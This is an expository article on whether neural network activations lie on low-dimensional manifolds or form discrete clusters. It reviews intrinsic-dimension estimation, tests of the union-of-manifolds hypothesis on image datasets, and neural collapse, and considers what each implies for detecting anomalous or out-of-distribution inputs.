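# Continuous manifolds and discrete clusters in neural network activations, and what they mean for anomaly detection

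## What it means for activations to form a manifold or clusters

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*. A layer with 2,000 units produces 2,000 numbers, which can be used as the coordinates of a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. Each input then corresponds to one point, and a thousand inputs form a cloud of a thousand points.

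Researchers describe the shape of such clouds of activation vectors in two main ways. The points may spread along a smooth surface of few dimensions, called a *manifold*, or gather in separate groups, called *clusters*. This difference matters for anomaly detection, which identifies inputs unlike those a system normally receives, because many detectors evaluate a new input by where its activation vector lies relative to those of ordinary inputs.

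Most of these detectors use the *penultimate layer*, the last layer before a classifier's output scores. The classifier computes the score of each class ("cat", "lorry") as a weighted sum of the activations in that layer, so training has to arrange those activations in a way that lets flat boundaries separate the classes. With language models, researchers must also choose which tokens' vectors to use, because each layer produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, whereas a photograph gives one vector per layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) explains that researchers often keep only the last token's vector because it carries information about the whole text up to that point.

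### Rings, blobs and arcs

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some dimension from close up. A circle is a manifold because any short enough stretch of it looks like a straight line. A figure of eight is not, because its crossing looks like an X under any magnification. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) makes the idea exact by requiring that around every point some smooth change of coordinates turns the nearby part of the set into a piece of flat *d*-dimensional space.

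The *intrinsic dimension* of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A ring drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle alone locates a point on it. The *ambient dimension* is the dimension of the surrounding space, which is two for the paper and, for activations, the number of units in the layer.

The *support* of a distribution is the region where its points can fall. The ring's support is the circle itself, which excludes the centre even though the centre is the average of all the dots. A support is *connected* if you can travel between any two of its points without leaving it. The ring is connected, but two filled discs in opposite corners of the sheet are not, and neither are two separate arcs drawn like a pair of brackets.

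A *cluster* is a dense group of points separated from other groups by a region with few or no points. Because that region need not be empty, a distribution can have separate clusters even when its support, the region where points can occur, is connected. For example, samples from two well-separated Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions in a plane form two visible clusters. But the density of a Gaussian never reaches zero, so the support of the pair is the entire plane, which is connected, however far apart the two centres are.

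### The manifold hypothesis

The *manifold hypothesis* is the claim that high-dimensional real-world data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. It became more popular after 2000 with algorithms such as Isomap and locally linear embedding, which try to recover the manifold from samples. Cayton (2005) wrote in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, a survey of these methods, that the dimensionality of many datasets is "only artificially high" because each data point may have thousands of features but depend on only a few underlying parameters. A standard example is a set of photographs of one object lit by a moving lamp, where each image has thousands of pixels but the images differ only in the lamp's position, which takes a few numbers to describe.

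The hypothesis is appealing partly because it would explain why learning from such data works at all. The number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. At ten points per axis, a line needs 10 points, a cube needs 1,000, and a 100-dimensional space needs 10^100. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a learning algorithm only has to cover that surface. This argument rests on the success of machine learning, and it doesn't establish what the surface looks like or whether there is only one.

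The hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy when stated loosely, since a long and twisted enough curve can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan therefore consider only manifolds with dimension *d*, volume at most *V* and *reach* at least τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. For a circle it equals the radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A manifold has a small reach if it bends tightly or if separate parts of it nearly touch. They then test whether some such manifold has a mean squared distance to the data below about ε, so the data can lie near the manifold without lying exactly on it.

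The number of samples this test needs depends on *d*, *V*, τ, ε and the desired confidence, but not on the ambient dimension. It depends partly on the term *V*/τ^*d*, so halving the reach τ multiplies that term by 4 for a two-dimensional surface and by 1,024 for a ten-dimensional one. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of samples. Fefferman and colleagues showed that one can test the hypothesis in principle, but people who work with real activations rely on rougher measurements, mainly estimates of dimension.

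### The cluster assumption

The clustered description has a longer history in machine learning. Labelled data cost more than unlabelled data, so from the 1970s statisticians tried to improve classifiers with unlabelled examples, typically by fitting one Gaussian to each class. In *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) give the usual statement of the idea behind this work, the *cluster assumption*, which is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. If it holds, one can run a clustering algorithm on all the data and use a few labelled points to assign a class to each cluster.

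An equivalent version of the assumption puts the boundary between classes in a region of low density. For example, a shape on the boundary between handwritten zeros and ones would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. The assumption allows a class to form several clusters, so sevens with and without a crossbar may form two.

Chapelle and colleagues also offer a general reason to believe it, suggesting that people would probably never have divided objects into classes if the objects had formed a densely populated continuum. This argument is weak because people do divide continua. For example, they describe each other as "tall" or "short", although the distribution of heights has no gap between the two. Whether a named class corresponds to a cluster therefore needs to be checked case by case.

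The manifold hypothesis concerns only the inputs, while the cluster assumption links inputs to labels. The cluster assumption can therefore fail even when the data form clearly separated clusters. For example, photos might cluster by the camera that took them but be labeled by the animal they show.

### How one dataset can fit both descriptions

The literature has mostly held the manifold and cluster views at once. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists "manifolds" and "natural clustering" as separate general assumptions about the world, but defines natural clustering in terms of manifolds. Each class has its own manifold, small movements along that manifold preserve the class, and a straight line between examples of different classes usually crosses a region of low density. The pair of arcs is the simplest example, since each arc is both a cluster and a one-dimensional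 manifold.

A year earlier, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues built an algorithm on the combination in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*. It used unlabelled data to estimate the directions along the surface at each training point. It then penalised the classifier for changing its output in those directions, because a slight shift or rotation of a picture seldom changes what the picture shows. On several datasets, the method was more accurate than any earlier method without built-in knowledge of the domain. These results suggest that the combined assumption is useful, but they do not measure any gap between the classes, because a classifier can benefit from the local directions whether or not the surfaces are disconnected.

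Under the formal definition, a manifold doesn't have to be connected, so several separate rings can form a single one-dimensional manifold. But a manifold must have the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, find this too restrictive because they see no reason to expect a handwritten 8 to vary in as many ways as a handwritten 1. They propose instead that the data lie on a *union of manifolds*, which consists of several disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions, and they tested this hypothesis on image datasets.

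Pieces may also touch. *Multi-Manifold Semi-Supervised Learning* (Goldberg, Zhu and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a dollar sign, an S with a bar through it. No gap separates the two pieces, so an algorithm that links each point to its nearest neighbours will connect the S to the bar at the crossings. Goldberg and colleagues instead compared the local spread of points around different places, using a distance from 0 to 1. In their illustration, two patches of similar geometry scored 0.02, patches that differed in density scored 0.28, and patches that differed in dimension or orientation scored 1. Local geometry can therefore distinguish pieces even where the support is connected.

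The reverse case causes more trouble in practice. If 99% of the ring's dots fall near the top and bottom and only 1% along the two sides, the support is still a connected circle, but a clustering algorithm will report two groups. A sample of 100 dots has a 37% chance of containing none from the sides. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten on average, which begin to fill the gaps. An apparent gap in a small sample is therefore poor evidence of a gap in the support.

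For any real cloud of activations, it helps to ask separately whether the support is connected, whether the density is uneven, and how many dimensions each piece has. The answers vary independently, as the paper pictures show.

| Picture | Support connected? | Density uneven? | Dimension of each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, evenly covered | Yes | No | 1 |
| Ring, crowded at top and bottom | Yes | Yes | 1 |
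| Two evenly filled discs | No | No, within each disc | 2 |
| Two Gaussian blobs | Yes, strictly speaking | Yes | 2 |
| Two evenly covered arcs | No | No, within each arc | 1 |
| An even ring beside an even disc | No | No, within each piece | 1 and 2 |

"The data are clustered" could describe every row except the first. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because researchers answer one of these questions and draw a conclusion about another.

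### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Of the three, dimension has the most widely used estimator. Levina and Bickel derived it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004) from how the number of neighbours inside a small ball around a data point grows with the ball's radius. If the data lie on a curve, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and on an *m*-dimensional manifold it grows by a factor of 2^*m*. We can therefore estimate *m* from this growth rate without knowing the manifold itself.

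Let *T_j*(*x*) be the distance from the point *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from *k* neighbours is

$$\hat m_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a point lie at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, so *k* = 3. The two logarithms are ln(2/1) ≈ 0.693 and ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.288. Their average is 0.490, and its inverse is about 2.04, so the data look two-dimensional around this point.

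The formula comes from treating the density as constant inside the small ball and the neighbours as random arrivals (a Poisson process) as the ball expands. Under that model, the logarithm of *T_k*/*T_j* averages 1/*m* over the closer neighbours, so inverting the average gives the dimension. Dividing by *k* − 2 instead of *k* − 1 removes a small systematic error when *k* is large. With only three neighbours, this change halves the estimate, to 1.02 for the same point. An estimate from a single point with few neighbours is unreliable, so Levina and Bickel average over all points and over every *k* from 10 to 20. Brown and colleagues use a later variant that averages the inverses of the point estimates and inverts once at the end. Two points with estimates of 1 and 3 give 2 by the original rule and 1.5 by the variant.

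On a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the estimator returned 2.1 from 1,000 points, close to the true value of 2. It gave 4.3 for 698 images of an artificial face whose lighting and two viewing angles varied, and 3.1 for a video of a rotating hand. Three controls on a face produce a surface of at most three dimensions, and a hand that moves along a one-dimensional path traces a curve in the space of images. Levina and Bickel's argument that these values are reasonable, because several basic images are needed to represent the different poses, is therefore doubtful. Coarse sampling of a sharply bent surface, or noise, seems a likelier cause of the excess.

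When data are noisy, the estimated dimension depends on scale, whichever estimator is used. Levina and Bickel simulated points along a line in five-dimensional space with a little scatter around it. A sample of 100 points looked like a line, but with 2,000 points the nearest neighbours were close enough for the scatter to raise the estimate. Clusters can lower the estimate. If the third neighbour in the worked example belonged to another cluster at distance 20, the estimate would drop from 2.04 to 0.36. Levina and Bickel assume that all points come from one manifold, but mention that one can average within clusters instead, which is sensible when the support may be disconnected. The estimator also underestimates high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that for activations it fails to track the true dimension at all.

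### Pixels, activations and unusual inputs

Many of the classic results on manifolds concern raw data. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point with 4,096 coordinates, which are its pixel values and don't depend on any network. An activation vector is the output of a particular layer of a trained network when it processes that image. A set of images can have a very different shape in activation space than in pixel space, because training stretches some directions and compresses others. A finding about pixels therefore does not carry over to the penultimate layer, where clusters may reflect the training labels more than any division in the images.

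Brown and colleagues prove that a continuous function maps a connected support to a connected support. They apply the result to networks that generate images, but the proof needs only continuity, which the usual layers of a classifier also have. So if the images form a connected set, their activations at every layer do too. Training can stretch part of that set until hardly any inputs fall there, as on the ring with the sparse sides, but it cannot split the set. A layer can easily merge separate sets, for example by mapping every input to the same point.

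An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different distribution than the model's training data, such as a holiday photograph given to a model trained on chest X-rays. An *anomaly* is a data point that departs from a reference set of normal data. If the reference set contains only healthy lungs, an X-ray showing a tumour is an anomaly, even if the training data included tumours and the image is therefore not OOD. An OOD input can also go undetected if its activation vector falls among those of normal inputs.

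The shape of normal activations determines which points are far from normal. If they form a ring, a detector that measures distance from the average will rate the ring's empty centre as the most normal point. A detector that checks for nearby training points will flag the centre, but it may also flag ordinary inputs from sparse parts of the ring.

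## Image datasets that split into separate manifolds

Since a network cannot split a connected set of images, the activations of cats and lorries can be fully disconnected only if the photographs already form disconnected sets in pixel space. The union of manifolds hypothesis is that images do lie on separate manifolds in that space, possibly of different dimensions. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, proposed a practical test of a similar idea, but demonstrated it only on an artificial sphere and line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge. Brown and colleagues carried out the main test on standard image collections, checking separately whether the images form disconnected sets and whether those sets differ in dimension. The collections included MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (small grey pictures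 of clothing), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

### The connectedness test

Nobody can inspect the support of a distribution of images directly, so Brown and colleagues studied it using image generators. A generator of the kind they used draws a short list of random numbers, usually from a Gaussian distribution, and turns the list into an image with a neural network *G*. The support of the Gaussian is the whole space of such lists, which is connected, and *G* is continuous. Their result on continuous functions then implies that the generated images also have connected support.

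The idea of the proof is to move gradually from a list that *G* turns into a 2 to a list that it turns into an 8. The image changes without a jump, so *G*'s possible outputs include an unbroken path from the 2 to the 8. If real 2s and real 8s form disconnected sets, some images on that path belong to neither.

The full proof needs one more step, because the support of the generated distribution is the set of images that *G* produces plus any boundary points it lacks. Adding boundary points to a connected set leaves it connected, so the result holds. It also holds if the random numbers come from a mixture of several Gaussians, since the mixture's support is connected too.

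The proposition rules out an empty gap but allows a nearly empty one. Suppose *G* maps a Gaussian number to −1 if it is below −0.01 and to +1 if it is above 0.01, with a straight ramp in between. About 0.8% of the outputs fall on the ramp. Making the ramp ten times narrower reduces this to 0.08% but raises the slope from 100 to 1,000, and such steep functions are hard to learn. A single generator trained on disconnected data therefore has to leave stray samples in the gap or become very steep. Using a separate generator for each class avoids the problem. Brown and colleagues argued that if separate generators produce better images, the simplest explanation is that the data has disconnected support.

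The main experiments used *Wasserstein autoencoders* (WAEs). A WAE has an encoder, which compresses each image to a short code (20 numbers here), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution, so that one can draw random codes from it and decode them into new images.

Each per-class model had the same architecture as the single model and made the same number of passes over its own, smaller set of images, so the ten models together took as many training steps, and used as much computation, as the single model. But they had ten times as many parameters in total. To check whether the extra parameters explained any improvement, Brown and colleagues also trained a set of models on random parts of the data.

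### Scoring the generators

They scored the generators by *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. To compute it, one feeds both sets through Inception, a classifier trained on photographs, and records the activation vectors from a late layer. One then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each cloud of vectors, where the covariance matrix describes the cloud's spread in every direction. With *r* for real and *g* for generated images,

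$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and two clouds with the same mean and covariance score zero. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

FID is an awkward choice for this test because it can't detect a gap directly. Suppose half of the real values are −1 and half are +1, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A generator that produces a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect score, even though most of its output falls where there are no real data. A better FID therefore shows that the generated images match the real ones better overall, but not that the generator has stopped filling the gap.

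The table gives the WAE scores from Brown and colleagues, as means and standard errors over three runs. For the last row, they grouped the images into ten clusters by pixel values, without labels, and trained one model on each cluster.

| Training data | MNIST | FMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all images | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 89.8 ± 12.2 | 146.7 ± 1.2 | 145.0 ± 0.7 |
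| One model per random part | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 61.1 ± 3.6 | 77.6 ± 1.7 | 154.7 ± 0.5 | 146.5 ± 3.2 |
| One model per class | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 36.8 ± 1.4 | 83.7 ± 15.2 | 133.3 ± 0.5 | 209.9 ± 3.5 |
| One model per cluster | 11.4 ± 0.3 | 35.3 ± 4.3 | 97.6 ± 1.4 | 139.2 ± 1.7 | 134.3 ± 1.8 |

Using one model per class lowered the FID by almost 30% on MNIST and FMNIST and by 9% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data into random parts instead made the score worse on all three, so the extra parameters cannot explain the gain. When Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older relative of the WAE, one model per class again beat both the single model and the random split on these datasets.

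### Other explanations for the gain

The random-label control doesn't rule out a more important alternative, which is that a generator may do better on a class because the class is less varied than the full dataset, whether or not a gap surrounds it. A random part has all the variety of the full dataset but only a tenth of the examples. If someone cut an evenly covered ring into ten arcs, ten small generators trained on the arcs would probably also beat ten trained on random samples of the ring. A stronger control would take a dataset known to be connected, such as rendered views of one object from all angles, and divide it into neighbouring ranges of angle. If separate generators helped there too, the gain on MNIST would be poor evidence that the classes are disconnected.

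On CIFAR-100, using one model per class raised the FID by 45% compared with a single model. Brown and colleagues suggest that 500 training images per class are too few. The ten clusters are much larger on average, and using one model per cluster beat the single model, which is consistent with this explanation.

Their other results make the case less clear. They write that a conditional WAE, a single model that receives the class label as an extra input, outperforms the ordinary WAE on CIFAR-100, but in their own table it did much worse, scoring 206.0 against 145.0 (lower is better). The benefit of clusters disappeared with VAEs, which scored 217.8 with one model per cluster and 198.4 with a single model. But when they used a VAE followed by a second model that learns the distribution of its codes, one model per class scored 189.5 and a single model scored 204.0. This is the best evidence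 for separate classes in CIFAR-100, though it lacks a random-label control. It also means that 500 images per class are enough for some generators, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain the WAE's failure.

On SVHN, WAEs trained on random parts had the best average of the four rows in the table, but the standard errors for the single model and the per-class models are too large to rank the three. VAEs gave the expected order, with 86.4 for classes, 93.2 for a single model and 115.6 for random parts. A plausible reason for the weak WAE result is that house numbers vary so much in colour, lighting and blur that the digit accounts for little of the difference between two images. SVHN might then have separate groups that don't match the digits. A conditional WAE given the cluster as extra input scored 54.1, the best WAE result on this dataset, but separate WAEs trained on the same clusters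 scored 97.6, the worst in the table. Because the score depends so much on how a model uses the clusters, it is hard to draw any conclusion about SVHN's support.

Even perfect scores could not distinguish an empty gap from a very sparse one, because a generator does poorly on both for the same reason and a finite sample can miss a sparse region, as with the sides of the ring. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes may be connected, such as 1s and 7s in MNIST, since people can write shapes between the two. Their experiments are good evidence that regions with few images separate many classes of MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10. These classes therefore behave like clusters, but whether the support is strictly disconnected remains open.

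### The dimension of whole datasets

A manifold can consist of separate pieces as long as they all have the same dimension, so disconnection alone would not contradict the manifold hypothesis. Brown and colleagues' argument therefore depends more on the dimension estimates than on the FID scores.

Their starting point was *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the intrinsic dimension of seven entire datasets. It used the variant of Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour estimator that averages inverses. With 20 neighbours, the estimates were 13 for MNIST, 19 for SVHN, 23 for CIFAR-100, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have about 150,000 pixel values each. With three neighbours, the estimates were 7 for MNIST and 26 for ImageNet.

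To check these dimension estimates on realistic images, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 random inputs into an image. They varied a chosen number of inputs and fixed any others at zero, so the dimension of the generated images could be at most the number of inputs varied. For images of one dog breed, using 20 nearest neighbours, the estimate was 2.2 when two inputs varied and 19.0 when 16 varied, but only 31.3 when all 128 varied. The ImageNet estimate may therefore be far too low, consistent with the estimator's known tendency to underestimate high dimensions.

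The choice of estimator matters even more. For CIFAR-10, four methods gave estimates from 7 to 96, and one of them ranked MNIST above CIFAR-100. These results support the claim that image datasets have far fewer dimensions than pixels, but the individual numbers are useful mainly for comparisons made with the same method.

A single dimension estimate for a dataset can also hide large differences within it. Brown and colleagues mixed two equal-sized sets of generated golden retriever images, one made by varying a single input to BigGAN and the other by varying all 120 inputs of their version. The estimates were 3 and 22 for the separate sets and 5 for the mixture. Averaging the inverses of 3 and 22 and inverting the result gives about 5.3, so the low-dimensional set has much more influence on the combined estimate.

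### Differences between classes

Brown and colleagues therefore applied the estimator separately to each class in the five datasets and ImageNet. The estimates ranged widely across classes on every dataset except SVHN, and the pattern was mostly the same for different numbers of neighbours. To check whether sampling noise could produce such a range, they drew 11 random subsamples of each class, usually of 1,000 images. The estimates varied much more between classes than between subsamples of one class, again except on SVHN.

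This rules out chance, but the estimator's bias could still distort the size of the differences. The digits in SVHN had similar dimensions, so the per-class test gives no reason to reject a single manifold for that dataset. The similarity fits the idea that the digit label has little to do with how SVHN images vary.

The differences have small practical consequences. On CIFAR-100, classifiers were less accurate on classes of higher estimated dimension, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.27, so dimension accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy between classes. Giving high-dimensional classes more weight in training raised overall accuracy from 61.4% to 61.8%.

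In generators, matching the number of codes to each class's estimated dimension was not consistently better than using the same number for every class. Brown and colleagues explain that the harm from a wrong number of codes depends on how far it is from the true dimension. Replacing thousands of pixels with 20 codes removes most of the harm, and the remaining error of a few dimensions matters little. Matching did help on the artificial retriever dataset, where the two halves differed greatly in dimension, but the benefit shrank as that difference was reduced.

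### Differences within a class

In a union of manifolds, each connected piece must have the same dimension throughout. *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* (Wang and Wang, 2024) disputes that image data meets this requirement. Wang and Wang generated 50,000 small pictures of a rectangle and a disk, with one number per shape setting its position and size. The pictures form a two-dimensional surface where both numbers affect the image. Where the disk hides the rectangle, or the rectangle lies outside the frame, changing the rectangle's number leaves the picture unchanged, so only one dimension remains. About 27% of the pictures had a local dimension estimate below 1.5. The set is connected, because the pictures change continuously with the two numbers, but its dimension varies from place to place.

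The number of ways a real photograph can vary depends on what it shows. A beard adds ways for a portrait to vary, while a school bus can vary in far fewer ways when it is so distant that it takes up only a few yellow pixels. Wang and Wang therefore propose that images lie on *CW complexes*, which are sets built by gluing together pieces of different dimensions along their boundaries. A simple example is a disk with a line attached to its rim.

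To test real images, they compared local estimates within each class. Let *m* be the inverse of the estimated dimension at one image, computed from *k* neighbours. Their indicator is

$$I_k=\frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Mean}(m)^2}$$

On a *d*-dimensional manifold with smooth density, *m* is an average of *k* − 1 random terms, each with mean 1/*d* and standard deviation 1/*d*. Its variance is therefore about 1/((*k* − 1)*d*²), and the indicator is close to 1 for any *d*. If half of the points lie on a line and half on a surface, *m* averages 1 on the line and 0.5 on the surface, which raises the indicator to about 12 for *k* = 100. The indicator was 17.25 for the pictures of rectangles and disks.

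Wang and Wang found values near 1 for points on artificial ellipsoids, but well above 1 for every image class they tested from all six datasets that Brown and colleagues had used. MNIST's values were closest to 1, as one would expect if digits have fewer optional details than photographs.

A high indicator can also have other causes. Uneven density within a class makes the local estimates vary, and smooth ellipsoids do not control for that. The mathematical result assumes that *k* is much smaller than the number of images, but with 100 neighbours and 500 images per class, as on CIFAR-100, each neighbourhood covers a fifth of the class. The finding also contradicts the union of manifolds hypothesis only if each class is a single connected piece. If "dog" consists of several disconnected pieces of different dimensions, the indicator will be high, but the hypothesis can still be true. The artificial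 pictures are therefore stronger evidence than the indicator, because their support is connected by construction.

Schulte and Rügamer present the results of Brown and colleagues as evidence for a union of manifolds, and *PepCompass* (2025) extends the idea to peptides (short chains of amino acids). The latter paper found that the decoders of two peptide generators vary in fewer directions than their codes have dimensions. This supports a low dimension but does not test for gaps between manifolds.

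### Natural and medical images

The datasets in these tests all contain digits, clothing or everyday photographs. In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022), Konz, Gu and colleagues applied the same estimator to seven radiology datasets, using 7,500 images from each, half with and half without the condition of interest. The estimated dimension was 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, and 20 for chest X-rays. They concluded that radiology images generally have fewer dimensions than natural ones, but this depends on which datasets are compared. The chest X-ray estimate is less than half of ImageNet's 43 but higher than the estimates for MNIST and SVHN.

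The medical images had fewer dimensions than the natural ones but were not easier to classify, and all three X-ray collections were harder than ImageNet. With 2,000 training images, each additional dimension was associated with a loss of 1.9 percentage points of accuracy across the radiology datasets and 0.75 points across the natural ones.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) offers an explanation based on *label sharpness*, which also bears on whether classes are separate. For a dataset with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, label sharpness is one divided by the distance between the two closest images from opposite classes. It was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones, so the closest images from opposite classes were about 2.5 times as far apart in the natural datasets.

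This measure comes from samples of 1,000 images, and the smallest distance can only shrink as images are added, so it cannot establish a gap in the support either. But the difference between the two kinds of data is expected, given how their labels arise. A tumour can start from a few cells and grow, which suggests an unbroken series of scans from healthy to diseased, whereas no series of small realistic steps turns a cat into a lorry. Brown and colleagues did not test medical images, and their assumption that classes approximate connected pieces is much less plausible for them. A detector trained on healthy scans may have no gap to help it recognise early disease.

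## Image classifiers that pull each class towards a point

Training a classifier widens the gaps between classes in the penultimate layer, compared with any gaps in pixel space. The strongest evidence that activations form discrete clusters is *neural collapse*, the tendency of a classifier trained to near-zero error to pull each class's activations towards their mean and spread the means evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho first described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), after training 480 networks on MNIST, FMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and STL-10, another collection of colour photographs. All 480 were *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

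Papyan and colleagues studied what they call the *terminal phase of training*, when training continues after the network already classifies the training images correctly. Practitioners often continue because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is still above zero at that point. They set the start of this phase at 99.9% accuracy on the training images (99.6% for ImageNet) because several of the datasets contain wrong labels that can prevent a perfect score.

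### The four parts of neural collapse

Let *h* be the activation vector of a training image, μ_c the mean of these vectors for class *c*, μ_G the mean over all images and *C* the number of classes. Two covariance matrices describe the cloud. Σ_W records how far activations lie from their own class mean, and Σ_B how far the class means lie from the global mean:

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{Ave}\,(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{Ave}_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

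*Variability collapse* means that Σ_W shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up at nearly the same point.

*Even spacing* concerns the centred class means, μ_c − μ_G. They approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G)=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

This value follows from the symmetry. Centred means add up to zero when the classes are the same size. If *C* vectors of length one add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine *q*, the squared length of their sum is *C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*q* = 0, which gives *q* = −1/(*C* − 1). With three classes the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, and the means form an equilateral triangle around the global mean. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is almost a right angle. No arrangement with equal lengths and equal angles puts the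 means farther apart. Mathematicians call this arrangement a *simplex equiangular tight frame*, and it occupies *C* − 1 dimensions.

The network computes the score of class *c* as *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*, where *w_c* is a list of weights and *b_c* is a constant. During the terminal phase, each *w_c* comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of its class, a property called *alignment*.

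The *nearest-mean rule* is that the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)=\arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

The nearest-mean rule follows once the means are evenly spaced and the weights are aligned with them. The squared distance from *h* to μ_c equals ‖*h* − μ_G‖² − 2(*h* − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖². The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because the centred means have equal length. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product in the middle term, which is also what the aligned weights compute. For example, with three means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), an activation at (0.6, 0.3) has dot products of 0.6, −0.04 and −0.56 and distances of 0.5, 1.24 and 1.60, so both rules choose the first class.

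### Why continued training contracts the classes

The usual loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*. For one image it equals

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

where the *margin* *m_j* is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class *j*. The image is correctly classified once all its margins are positive, but the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite margins. Training therefore goes on increasing the margins long after the last error has disappeared.

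Training also tends to equalise the margins. Suppose a network with two classes gives two images margins of 2 and 6. Their average loss is 0.065, but it would be only 0.018 if both margins were 4. The image with the smaller margin contributes a gradient about 48 times as large, so training mostly increases the margins of the images closest to the boundary.

A network could also increase every margin by multiplying its weights by a large number. Papyan and colleagues trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this. If the length of the activation vectors is limited and the classifier weights are fixed, one vector gives the lowest loss for every image of class *c*. If two images of the class have different activation vectors, at least one deviates from this optimum. Even a deviation that leaves all the scores unchanged uses length that could have increased the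 margins. The same trade-off between classes favours spacing them evenly, provided that each class has the same number of training images, as the formal definition in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* assumes.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves the classifier towards the *max-margin* solution if the activations are fixed and flat boundaries can separate the classes. This solution has the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1. Papyan and colleagues proved that when the activations have contracted to evenly spaced means, the max-margin weights are proportional to the centred means. Variability collapse and even spacing therefore imply the other two parts, including alignment.

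The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that activation vectors can move freely. A real network has to compute them from pixels, and weight decay limits their length only indirectly. Several groups have proved that neural collapse occurs in a simplified model that makes the same assumption. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) object in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the loss then doesn't depend on the images, so only the labels can determine the result. They also cite an earlier experiment with random labels that supports this. If a network collapses even on random labels, its clusters reflect how people labelled the training images and are weak evidence of natural groups among them. The explanation also requires a definite label for each image, and images of ambiguous stages, such as a cell midway through a gradual change, collapse less readily.

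### Measuring the contraction

Since activations can grow or shrink as a whole during training, the size of Σ_W means little on its own. Papyan and colleagues compare it with the spread of the class means:

$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. In the triangle example, suppose each class has a standard deviation *s* in both directions of the plane. Then Σ_B is half the identity matrix and the ratio is 4*s*²/3, which is 0.12 when *s* is 0.3 and 0.013 when *s* is 0.1. During training, the ratio fell on all seven datasets and kept falling well into the terminal phase.

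This measure covers only the directions in which the class means differ, and there are at most *C* − 1 of these. In a ten-class network with 512 units in the penultimate layer, the pseudoinverse ignores 503 of the 512 dimensions, so each class could extend far in those dimensions without raising the ratio. A low value therefore shows that the classes are compact along the directions that separate them, but not that each class is a point.

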